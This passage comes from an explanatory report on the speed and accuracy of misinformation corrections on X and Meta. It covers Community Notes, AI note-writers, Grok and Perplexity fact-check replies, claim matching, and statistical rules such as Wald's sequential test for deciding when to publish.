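| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

The reconstruction leaves out some of X's filters, so the real figures may be lower. Many displayed notes are just above the threshold, where one hostile vote can remove them, while a small group can seldom get a bad note displayed. X's system therefore protects much better against false corrections than against missed claims. Under Laprevotte's rule, a single account could remove only 5.6% of displayed notes, but five accounts could get 17.7% of waiting notes displayed.

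Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, adopted X's method in 2025 when it ended its US fact-checking programme. According to Laprevotte, Meta publishes 6% of the notes people propose, an even smaller share than X. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries. In September Meta nonetheless began testing it in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there.

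Outsiders cannot measure Meta's delays or missed claims as they can X's. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reports that Meta publishes only the notes that succeed, although the Board said Meta had promised data comparable to X's. He collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms, and about a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose false posts Meta had barred its professional fact-checkers from flagging. Many others gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts.

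### Whether "helpful" means accurate

Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, who examined Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate. Vaccines suit the system well, however, because good sources exist and medical researchers broadly agree.

In other cases, accurate notes can be rated unhelpful and inaccurate ones helpful. R Street gives examples of AI notes that were correct but that raters rejected. One identified the origin of a meme character but missed the joke. Another correctly said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. "Not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes, appearing in 50.6% of their unhelpful ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Such a note does not mislead anyone about the facts, but a label under a joke still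 implies that something is wrong with the post.

Some displayed notes do not correct anything. In a sample of posts from the 2024 US election, Indicator found that only 67% of the notes rated helpful were on posts that made a checkable claim. Counting every displayed note as a successful correction therefore overstates how well the system works.

Raters judged AI and human notes about equally accurate. In Li and Bakker's data, critics called AI notes incorrect in 24.0% of cases and human notes in 22.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both this comparison and the random ratings in Laprevotte's replay measure what raters believed. A rater may dislike an accurate note or approve a false one, so a "helpful" share of 85.8% does not mean that 14% of the notes were wrong. No one has yet checked a large sample of displayed AI notes against the facts, so it is unknown how much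 accuracy is lost by publishing sooner.

Agreement among raters is weakest as a test of accuracy in the first hours of a story. Jay Baxter argues that people who usually disagree tend to agree only on accurate notes, but this assumes that some of them know the facts or can look them up. Raters could not have done so on the evening of the Southport attack, and a shared belief in the false name could have looked like consensus. X's ten-rating minimum and its hold gain only a little time in such cases.

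Waiting for agreement does not fully contain a false correction, because contributors can see notes that are still waiting. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI-written note that made a false claim about a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. Its author was a program that X lists as "Zesty Walnut Grackle", one of the top contributors to Community Notes. People took screenshots of the note before rating had finished, and the false claim spread without the note needing X's approval.

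## Chatbots and claim matching, which answer at once

Every Community Note has to wait for raters, even when a program wrote it in seconds. Chatbots on X answer without that wait. A user who doubts a post replies with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly under the question, without human review. Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, runs an account on X that works the same way.

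Claim matching is also fast, because the program detects when a new post repeats a claim people have already checked and reuses their verdict. A chatbot instead researches the claim on the spot.

### Quick answers to late questions

Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer questions in the data that Wack and Warren collected in January and February 2026. Their 47,899 questions were a 10% sample of those containing one of four common phrases, such as "is this true", so X users were asking roughly 8,000 such questions a day. X now limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers when demand is high.

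The larger count comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, for which Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-check request sent to Grok or Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The latest version of the paper reports 1,555,275 requests. In an earlier version, fact-checking made up 7.6% of everything users asked the two bots.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that the median request to verify something came six hours after the post. In Chuai and colleagues' data on posts with notes, the typical post had collected half of its reposts by about that time. Because a chatbot answers only after somebody asks, even an instant answer arrives when about half of the resharing is over.

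Grok still responds much earlier than Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 21 hours before the first displayed note on posts that users asked Grok about. In newer data from Wack and Warren, 968 posts had a displayed note, but only 55 of those notes were visible before the first question to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question.

But few people see the answers. The median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. Grok's answer sits in the thread below a post, under somebody else's question, so people scrolling through a feed don't see it, whereas a Community Note appears on the post itself. Wack and Warren recovered about thirty Grok answers for every post that carried a displayed note. At 44 views each, those thirty would get about 1,300 views in total, while the average noted post in Slaughter and colleagues' study got about a million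 views after its note appeared. The real gap is probably smaller, since a few Grok answers in popular threads must reach far more people than the median one, and a few very popular posts raise Slaughter's average.

A chatbot's answer does little to slow a false claim, because most of the people who spread the claim never see the answer. The small audience also limits the damage from a wrong answer. If Grok tells one user that a genuine video is fake, it misleads far fewer people than a note with the same mistake would. This is a reasonable argument for letting chatbots publish without review, except when many people ask about the same post and get the same wrong answer, or when someone shares a screenshot of the answer.

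### Little overlap with Community Notes

Grok and Community Notes mostly deal with different posts. In Bobek's sample of 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about, 4.9% received a note, whether or not X displayed it. Among the posts that users wanted verified, about 10% received a note and 2.2% had one that X displayed. Wack and Warren, who looked only at requests for verification, found at least one proposed note on 15.6% of the posts and a displayed note on 3.3%. More popular posts were somewhat more likely to have a displayed note, and weighting by likes raises the share to 5.3%.

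Asking Grok about a post also does not seem to draw note-writers to it. When Bobek and colleagues controlled for a post's popularity and subject, the number of questions it received did not predict whether it would get a helpful note.

Grok may have drawn people away from Community Notes across the platform. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the trend in Community Notes from the three months before Grok's launch in March 2025 and compared it with what followed. According to Indicator, requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the trend. A projection from three months cannot rule out other causes. But if some people now ask Grok instead of writing or rating notes, Grok makes notes slower to appear, because a shortage of raters is one reason they take so long.

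### How often the answers are right

Renault, Mosleh and Rand hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts that users had asked the bots about. On 188 posts, the verdict from Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025, matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers matched one another only 59.3% of the time, so a fourth professional would probably have scored about the same as Grok.

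Agreement and accuracy are different things, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that every verdict is either "true" or "false", and that people and bots make their mistakes independently. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 72% of the time, then

share of posts on which they agree = 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 60%

A chatbot that is right 68% of the time would agree with either of them on 0.68 × 0.72 + 0.32 × 0.28 ≈ 58% of posts. These results are close to the real ones, so a chatbot that agrees with a fact-checker on 58% of posts could still be right about two-thirds of the time. On the same assumptions, the real 1.4-point gap in agreement would correspond to a gap of about three points in accuracy.

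Real raters can also choose a verdict between true and false. In an earlier version of the study, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had judged and directly contradicted each other on 13.6%. On the remaining third, at least one gave an in-between verdict. If fact-checkers disagree in the same way, many of their disagreements are between "false" and "mostly false", and neither verdict would mislead a reader much.

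The overall figure also doesn't show whether a chatbot makes the same kinds of mistakes as a professional. Fact-checkers might disagree mainly over borderline posts, while a chatbot might handle those well but occasionally call a genuine video fake. A better test would count how often the chatbot contradicted the fact-checkers on only the posts where all three agreed.

The sample is also small enough, at 188 posts, that chance alone could move Grok's figure by about seven points in either direction. The earlier version used 100 posts and gave a worse result for the bots, with agreement of 54.5% for Grok, 57.7% for Perplexity and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that developers can run outside X did better than the public bot, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The public bot may do worse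 because it has to reply within seconds, in which case X is giving up some accuracy for speed.

Chatbots could avoid some mistakes by declining to answer, but they now do so less often. NewsGuard tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, according to The Decoder, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, and the share on which they repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The share on which they refuted the claim therefore rose from 51% to 65%, but among the questions they answered, it fell from 74% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to updates that made chatbots respond to more prompts and gave them access to the web. The newest models may do better, but Grok still seldom declined to give a verdict in early 2026.

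### Doubters who doubt true posts

When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. The share varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science, climate and the environment. The public seems to expect a share close to this. In a survey of 1,000 American adults in September 2026, the median guess was that Grok answers "true" to between 45% and 54% of such questions.

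Wack and Warren checked some of the verdicts by giving 600 of the questions to Perplexity. Among those it could settle, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Per thousand clear verdicts, that works out as follows:

| Grok's verdict | Number | Perplexity would agree | Perplexity would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 514 | 433 | 81 |
| False | 486 | 388 | 98 |

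If Perplexity were always right, Grok would be issuing 98 false corrections and rating 81 false posts as true in every thousand verdicts. The actual numbers could be lower, because Perplexity may be wrong in some of the disagreements, or higher, because two programs that read the same web pages can make the same mistakes.

A system that serves doubters therefore has to confirm claims as well as refute them. About half of the people whose question gets a clear verdict are doubting a post that is probably true, and Community Notes cannot help them because X does not display notes that vouch for a post. Contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts Wack and Warren studied, over a quarter of the total, and 60.6% of the ratings on these notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. X's documentation mentions a plan to let confirming notes earn "helpful"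 status, which they would need before X could display them.

Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Wack and Warren examined 118,112 claims that 39 English-language organisations had checked since 1995, and the organisations had rated 8% of them true. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers readers' questions, was the outlier, rating 73.7% of its claims true. Fact-checkers who choose their own claims naturally look for false ones, but many claims that the public doubts and asks them to check are true.

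Confirming claims brings its own danger, since a wrong "true" raises belief in a false claim.

### Mistakes in breaking news

In many of the documented errors about breaking news, a chatbot confirms a false claim. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, posts claimed that data from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showed China sending cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Six days after the first post, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also told users it was true, and Perplexity's answer cited "multiple credible reports".

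Half of the professional fact-checks in the study of the 2022 midterms took less than six days, so haste does not explain this error. If the false reports are easier to find than any refutation, a chatbot that searches the web may become more confident in them over time. On the night of the Bondi Beach attack, Grok likewise named the wrong man after better evidence was public. Waiting improves an answer only if someone checks the claim and publishes the result in the meantime, and if the chatbot can distinguish that work from reports that repeat the claim.

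Wars are an especially hard test for chatbots. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that users turned to chatbots during India's four-day conflict with Pakistan and found more falsehoods. False material in the June war between Israel and Iran included AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled pictures from other conflicts, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the next war in the region, which began on 28 February 2026, brought far more manipulated content, which reached many more people. ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, found that Grok misjudged some manipulated material but also gave correct answers that cited fact-checkers.

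### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested how much a published fact-check helps chatbots. It asked several, including ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini, about false claims and fake content circulating online, both before and after publishing its own articles on them. In August 2026 it reported 39 major errors in the chatbots' answers.

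Its list of mistakes from before the articles covers more than twenty stories. The list from afterwards has six entries, five of which are earlier mistakes that a chatbot went on making. These are some of the stories:

| Story | Wrong before the article | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
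| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| March of September 2025 presented as one in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| AI-generated video of a cost of living protest | Grok | Grok |
| Fake image of an Iranian children's funeral | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |

The most likely explanation is that the chatbots found the articles, or other reports that had come out by then. If so, a chatbot is least reliable in the hours before anyone has checked a claim, when its speed would matter most. It can answer in a minute then, but it is often wrong about fakes. Once a fact-check is published, the chatbot is usually right, but readers could also look up the fact-check themselves. The chatbot still helps people who would never have searched for it.

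Some of the improvement after an article is published may be luck, because chatbots do not always give the same answer twice. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the results of asking leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were reliable on many of the 22 questions examined closely, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. The failures included outdated figures presented as current, rules for one part of the UK applied to the whole country, and answers that changed from day to day.

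The August list also does not give a general error rate. Most of its stories involve pictures or video, but only 5% of the answered questions in Wack and Warren's data were about whether an image or video was real. Chatbots may do much better on the plain factual claims that make up most requests.

Besides wrong confirmations, the list includes a correct rejection made for a false reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a post with footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, calling the footage AI-generated. The footage was genuine, and the real problem was the caption. Gemini gave the same false reason again after Full Fact's article. Anyone who believed the answer would doubt the footage wherever else they saw it.

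A test of political claims also suggests that finding the right evidence is the main difficulty. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers asked 15 models to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. Web search improved the results only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled their average score on a measure that counts all six labels equally. Those summaries came from the organisation whose verdicts the models had to predict, so the models were doing something close to claim matching rather than judging the claims for themselves.

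### Reusing a verdict

A claim-matching program keeps a store of claims and images that people have checked. It compares each new post with these and, if one is similar enough, attaches the old verdict. The original check may have taken days, but it was finished before the new post appeared, and the comparison takes moments, so even the first reader can see the correction. In terms of the earlier calculation, nearly all of the new post's reposts are still to come at that point.

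Outside the United States, Meta uses matching to extend the work of its fact-checking partners. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, when a partner rates a post false, Meta adds a notice, sharply reduces the post's reach, and warns people who try to share it or already have. Software then looks for content that is the same or almost the same and adds notices to that too. When a partner rates a post true, Meta adds no label, but on Facebook it attaches the fact-checker's article, which gives people who doubted the post some of the confirmation they lack on X.

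In many countries, Meta may also show a post lower in the feed before anyone has reviewed it if software predicts the post is misinformation. This is a circuit breaker in use, but Meta's page does not give the share of slowed posts that turn out to be true.

Meta generally does not apply a verdict to posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small difference in phrasing can decide whether a claim is true. During the Los Angeles vote count, for example, "A news site showed no new votes for Pratt" was briefly true, while "Pratt received no new votes" was false. A program that matched the two would wrongly correct the accurate post.

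The rarity of repeats makes this problem worse. Suppose that a platform compares a million posts with one checked claim, and 1,000 of them really repeat it:

| Matching rule | Repeats found | Other posts wrongly matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: finds 90% of repeats, wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 others | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Strict: finds 50% of repeats, wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 others | 500 | 10 | 98% |

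The loose rule classifies 99.9% of posts correctly, yet more than half of its notices are wrong. Meta's rule, like the strict one, misses many claims so that few notices appear on the wrong posts.

Even an exact match can mislead if the context has changed. The march video in Full Fact's test is genuine, and it was misleading only because people presented it as footage of a march that took place eight months later. A program that matched only the video would also flag posts that gave the right date. A program can avoid this by comparing captions too, but it may then miss a new caption that makes the same false claim.

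Verdicts can also go out of date. A fact-check from early 2025 could rightly have said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, but he has since taken office. In Full Fact's later round of questions, Grok still said he was not mayor. Checks of claims about who holds an office, what a rule requires or how many people have died should therefore carry a date after which software stops reusing them, or at least flags them for a person to review.

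Missed matches are easier to document. An older analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found 23 copies of a meme that blamed "other Black kids" for the murder of a Black teenager in Chicago. The Associated Press had already reported that the murder investigation was still open, but Facebook's software had not recognised the other versions. Someone who crops a picture or retypes the text can unintentionally defeat a strict matching rule.

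Matching also copies the original fact-checkers' verdict to other posts, so if the verdict is wrong, the software may put the error on thousands of posts within hours. The same software can find those posts and remove the notices nearly as quickly, but it is harder to reach the readers who saw the notices in the meantime.

### The supply of checked claims

Claim matching works only while people keep adding to the store of checked claims, and Meta has cut back on that work. Since it ended its American fact-checking programme, people in the United States no longer see fact-checking labels, according to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*. Notices continue in other countries, including those in Latin America where Meta is testing Community Notes as a replacement. Meta has given no timeline for ending the programme there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace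 fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

Meta's plans for fact-checking in Europe are less settled. Early in 2026 the company said it had no concrete plans to end fact-checking in Poland or other European markets, according to XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*. But in its *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025 under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, Meta commits only to keep evaluating its European practices in light of developments such as Community Notes.

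A Meta spokesperson told Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, that on a given day the company labels twice as many American posts with notes as it did under the old fact-checking programme. But the notes mostly appear on different posts. Mantzarlis found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. On X the figure was 20.5%. Where Meta's fact-checking programme still runs, a partner's rating of "false" is enough to put a notice on the post.

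Meta's other figures are of little use for judging speed or accuracy. After a year and a half, its American programme had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and over 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor, and suggests that people whose notes are never published may lose interest in writing more.

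The Oversight Board objected to the Latin American plan partly because the notes often rely on professional fact-checks. Results from Full Fact and ASL19 suggest that chatbots do too. If Meta's partners in Latin America lose its funding and publish less, X's note writers and chatbots there will have less to cite, although X had no part in the decision.

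## How to calculate when to publish

Suppose that a program has drafted a correction, and that a fact-checker or the police will settle the question within hours. The operator can publish the draft now or hold it until then. Four quantities decide which is better:

- p is the probability that the claim is false, on the evidence available now.
- s is the share of the claim's remaining audience that will still be to come when the full check ends.
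- b is the benefit to each reader of a right correction.
- k is the harm to each reader of a wrong one.

If the operator publishes now, each remaining reader gains b if the claim is false and loses k if it is true, so the average result per reader is pb − (1 − p)k. If the operator waits, a true claim gets no correction, and a false one gets a correction that reaches only the share s, so the average result is psb. Publishing now is therefore better when

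pb − (1 − p)k > psb

which rearranges to

p(1 − s)b > (1 − p)k

The left side is the benefit lost by correcting late, and the right side is the harm of correcting a claim that turns out to be true. The inequality assumes that the full check is always right, that a wrong correction reaches the whole remaining audience, and that nobody withdraws it.

In the data from Tokita and colleagues, the average false article had not yet reached 39% of its receptive audience after six hours, so s is 0.39 for a six-hour check that starts when the article appears. If the operator is 90% sure that the claim is false, publishing now is better unless a wrong correction does more than about 5.5 times the harm that a right one prevents. At 60%, the limit falls to about 0.9, so publishing now is better only if a wrong correction does slightly less harm than a right one prevents.

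In the experiments on wrong fact-checks, the harm ratio, k/b, was about 1.2 for the newer chatbots, and it may be nearer 3 when few readers believed the false claim anyway. At a ratio of 1.2, an operator whose check takes six hours should publish early only if the claim is at least 66% likely to be false. The threshold rises to 83% at a ratio of 3.

### Stakes, speed and withdrawal

Higher stakes do not favour speed if b and k rise by the same factor, because only their ratio matters. Suppose a post warns that a town's tap water is contaminated. Wrongly calling the warning false could make people ill, while leaving a false warning uncorrected would lead them to buy bottled water they don't need. If k is 100 times b, the operator needs to be 99.4% sure the warning is false before publishing early.

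Southport was close to the opposite case. An accurate correction on the Monday evening might have helped prevent an attack on a mosque, while readers who wrongly doubted a true name would have lost little by waiting a day for the police. If k was a fifth of b, publishing "this name is false" was worthwhile at any probability above 25%. The calculation is weak here because it counts only consequences. At 30%, the program would be telling readers something it had reason to think untrue. Saying that nobody had confirmed the name would have avoided this.

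The value of s depends on how fast the rumour spreads. If it spreads evenly over a month, less than 1% of its audience sees it during a six-hour check, so even at p = 0.9 the operator should wait unless k is below about a thirteenth of b.

The case for publishing early also weakens as the end of the check approaches. The average false article had lost half its receptive audience after three hours. For an operator deciding at that point, with the check still due to end at hour six, s is 0.39 / 0.50 = 0.78. The table gives the largest harm ratio at which early publication is still better:

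| Probability that the claim is false | Decision at hour 0 | Decision at hour 3 | Operator withdraws a wrong correction when the check ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 95% | 11.6 | 4.2 | 19.0 |

An operator who was not confident enough to publish in the first hour therefore should not do so in the fourth without better evidence.

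The last column drops the assumption that a wrong correction stays up. If the operator removes it as soon as the check ends, it reaches only the people who arrive before then. When true and false claims lose their audiences equally fast, that is the same share, 1 − s, on both sides of the inequality. The share cancels, leaving

pb > (1 − p)k

so neither the speed of the rumour nor the length of the check matters. From the end of the check onwards, both policies show readers the same thing. Before that, publishing is a bet on whether the claim is false.

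Promptly withdrawing mistaken corrections thus makes early publication much easier to justify, but it does not correct what early readers already believe or reverse any lasting loss of trust in the corrector. If that loss is about the same for a small post as for a popular one, it is a reason to save early corrections for posts that many people have yet to see.

Two other assumptions matter less or are easier to adjust. If the full check gives the wrong answer one time in ten, waiting is worth slightly less, and at p = 0.9 the limit at hour 0 rises from 5.5 to 6.1. If the claim would reach more people when true than when false, the operator should multiply k by the ratio of the two audiences, which can be a large adjustment for mainstream news.

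### Evidence that arrives in pieces

A program usually gets its evidence bit by bit, without knowing when the checking will end. After each piece, it can publish, drop the matter or keep looking. Statisticians have studied this choice since the Second World War, when a US navy captain objected that fixed-length weapons tests were wasteful because an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds which method was better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who invented sequential testing to solve it.

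Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a rule for gathering cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose, at whatever risks of error the investigator can afford. The rule works with odds. Each piece of evidence changes them as follows:

new odds that the claim is false = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is false ÷ chance of it if the claim is true)

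Suppose an operator will tolerate wrongly correcting 1% of true claims and missing 10% of false ones. Under Wald's rule, the program publishes a correction once the combined evidence is about 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. It drops the claim once the evidence is about ten times more likely if the claim is true. Until then, it keeps gathering evidence.

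The operator's confidence should also depend on the base rate. If somebody already doubts a claim and it starts at even odds of being false, evidence that favors falsehood by 90 to 1 makes it 99% likely to be false. In a general scan where 5% of posts are false, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same evidence makes a post 83% likely to be false.

*QuickStop* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. The researchers wanted speed because false claims can do harm within minutes. In 2013, a tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account falsely claiming that Barack Obama had been injured made the Dow Jones index fall 150 points in two minutes.

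QuickStop uses the pair of accounts involved in each repost, not the content of the posts. It sorts these pairs into four classes according to how typical they are of false stories. After a repost in the class most typical of true news, the next one fell into the class most typical of false stories 1.2% of the time for true news and 42.1% of the time for false. That second repost therefore multiplies the odds that the story is false by 35, which raises the probability from 50% to 97%, or from 5% to 65%.

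Wei and colleagues assign a penalty to each wrong verdict and a smaller one to each repost of a false story before the verdict. In one version, a wrong verdict carries the same penalty as 200 reposts of a false story. They prove that the best policy is to decide as soon as the probability that the story is false leaves a fixed range. In tests, their program, QuickStop, was right about 93% of the time after an average of 15 reposts, and none of the ten rival programs was as accurate even after 500.

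Half of the stories in those tests were false. If only 5% of stories were false, and the program were equally accurate on true and false ones, only about 41% of its corrections would be right. It would also tend to misjudge a true story that attracted accounts with a history of sharing false ones.

The edges stay fixed in QuickStop because waiting for each extra repost adds the same penalty. Frazier and Yu show in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that when the deadline is uncertain, the edges move towards each other and eventually meet, so the decision-maker accepts weaker evidence as time runs out. That suits a rumour about an approaching event, such as a vote or a march, because a correction would do little good afterwards.

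A deadline does not always favour an early decision. If every decision before the deadline earns the same reward, deciding early gains nothing. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that in one standard case, a test of the mean of normally distributed measurements, the best test never decides before the last moment.

The bound for publishing rises as a claim gets older, because an hour's wait loses a smaller share of the remaining audience. In Tokita's data, the average false article lost roughly 21% of its remaining receptive audience per hour during the first three hours and about 8% per hour during the next three. If conclusive evidence is always an hour away and k is 1.2 times b, the program should publish at 85% confidence in the early period and 94% in the later one. If the audience shrank by the same percentage every hour, the bound would stay the same.

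### Programs that learn when to stop

The costs that QuickStop needs are hard to set, so some researchers train programs to learn from examples when to publish. In research on early rumour detection, a program reads the posts about a story in order and decides after each one whether to give a verdict or read on.

*CED* (2018) describes a program that stops the first time its predicted probability passes a fixed threshold. Its training rewards it for passing the threshold early and staying above it afterwards. Another program, HEARD, waits until it estimates that its prediction will not change again, which can take a long time if noisy posts keep changing the prediction.

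*LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (Zeng, Shao and colleagues, 2025) separates deciding when to judge a story from judging it. A small program monitors the posts and decides when to stop, and a language model then judges the story once. To train the small program, the researchers first had the language model make a prediction after every post. They then rewarded the program for stopping at the point where the predictions became right and stayed right, and gave a smaller reward for stopping at the first right prediction. They penalised it for behaving as if predictions that had settled on the wrong answer were correct.

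The researchers gave every method the same 50 labelled examples. The table shows results on PHEME, a collection of conversations about news events. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many rumours and non-rumours a method identifies and how often its labels are right.

| Method | Score | Share of posts read before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ERD | 0.487 | 100% |
| CED | 0.453 | 98% |
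| HEARD | 0.501 | 27% |
| ChatGPT, from the first post only | 0.604 | One post |
| ChatGPT, with the program that decides when to stop | 0.646 | 21% |

ERD read every post because its training penalised an early mistake heavily and a delay only slightly. With few training examples, it never learned that stopping early could be worth the risk. The newer method did better, but most of its improvement over the three older programs came from the language model, which beat them all after a single post.

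A score of 0.65 is far too low for publishing corrections without review. Another problem is that a "rumour" in PHEME is a story that nobody had verified when it spread, and some of those stories were true. The timing was also unreliable. On another dataset, the same method used 53% of the posts on average, but the share varied enormously between five runs. Such a program is more useful for choosing which stories a person should look at next.

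### Deciding what to check, and when

A platform can also act on its readers' doubts. Kim, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News*, consider a system in which readers flag suspicious stories and the platform sends some of them to fact-checkers. The more people who see a story first, the better the flags show whether it is false, and the more people a false story will have misled. Their algorithm, Curb, balances the two by setting a checking rate for each story, the chance per hour that it goes to a fact-checker:

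checking rate = c × people seeing the story per hour × estimated share of them being misled

Here c is smaller when checks cost more. Kim and colleagues prove that this rule is best under their assumptions. The estimated share depends on the fraction of viewers who have flagged the story and on how well flags have identified false stories in the past. In their main simulation, 30% of viewers flag a false story, 1% flag a true one, and about 15% of stories are false. The estimated share is then 0.11 + 0.73 × the fraction who flagged.

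Suppose 20 of a story's first 100 viewers flagged it and 1,000 people an hour are now seeing it. Curb estimates that it is misleading about 260 people an hour. If a second story has one flag from its first 100 viewers and 5,000 people an hour are seeing it, the estimate is about 590. Curb would therefore probably check the second story first, although under the simulation's own assumptions that story is almost certainly true and the first is almost certainly false. Wald's method would multiply the evidence from each viewer, whereas Curb in effect averages it. Averaging may be useful on a real platform, because groups can organise to flag a true story, in which case their flags are not independent evidence.

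Kim and colleagues tested Curb on real reposts from Twitter and Weibo, but simulated the views and flags because the data did not include them. The Twitter test included only seven false stories. Curb did about as well as a version given the true flagging rates, and in most cases did better than simpler rules such as checking a story after a set number of flags.

Kim and colleagues also assumed that checks are instant, which makes s equal to 1 in the inequality, so nobody would ever need to publish before checking. They note that the model could include a delay. With a delay of a day, it would be better to send fast-growing stories for checking sooner, before the flags were clear, and to decide separately what to show readers in the meantime.

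A platform should not always check the most suspicious stories first, because it can leave some of the checking to readers. *Fake News Propagation and Detection* (Papanastasiou, 2020) models a platform that watches readers decide whether to check an article themselves before sharing it. In this model, the best policy is not simply to inspect more as an article looks more likely to be false.

### Steps between silence and a verdict

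An operator who is too unsure to publish a correction can still do something in the meantime. Suppose that a "not yet verified" label gives readers of a false claim a fraction g of the benefit of a full correction, and does readers of a true claim a fraction h of the harm of a wrong one. Suppose also that the operator removes the label, or a wrong correction, as soon as the check ends. If true and false claims lose their audiences equally fast, then

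the label beats silence when p × g × b > (1 − p) × h × k

a full correction beats the label when p × (1 − g) × b > (1 − p) × (1 − h) × k

Suppose a label does half the good of a correction and a fifth of the harm, and k is three times b. The best action is then to say nothing if the probability that the claim is false is below 55%, show the label between 55% and 83%, and publish the correction above 83%. If the label does the same fraction of a correction's harm as of its good (h = g), there is no range in which showing it is best.

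The chatbot experiments by He and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether h is smaller than g. In one, calling a headline "unverifiable" had about 63% of the effect of calling it "false" when the headline was false and 66% when it was true, so the "unverifiable" label was not the best choice at any probability. In the other, the label had 78% of the effect on false headlines, and trust in true headlines rose slightly, so the label was better than silence at any probability. An operator would have to test its own wording on true claims before relying on it.

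TikTok (2021) introduced such a label, a banner for videos with unsubstantiated claims, and a prompt that appears when a viewer tries to share one. In its test, the rate of sharing fell by 24% and likes by 7%. Gizmodo reported that TikTok aimed the banner especially at "unfolding events" and also kept the labelled videos out of its main recommendation feed. The figures combine all the labelled videos, so they don't measure how much the banner reduced sharing of true ones.

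A circuit breaker, which limits a post's views, follows a similar rule. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, B the benefit to someone whom the limit keeps from seeing a false claim, and K the harm to someone who sees a true one late or not at all. The fraction of views removed multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving pB > (1 − p)K. A gentler limit does less harm to true posts but also less good against false ones, so being gentler doesn't by itself justify acting on weaker evidence. Acting on weaker evidence is justified only if K is small, which it usually is because most news loses little of its value in a few hours.

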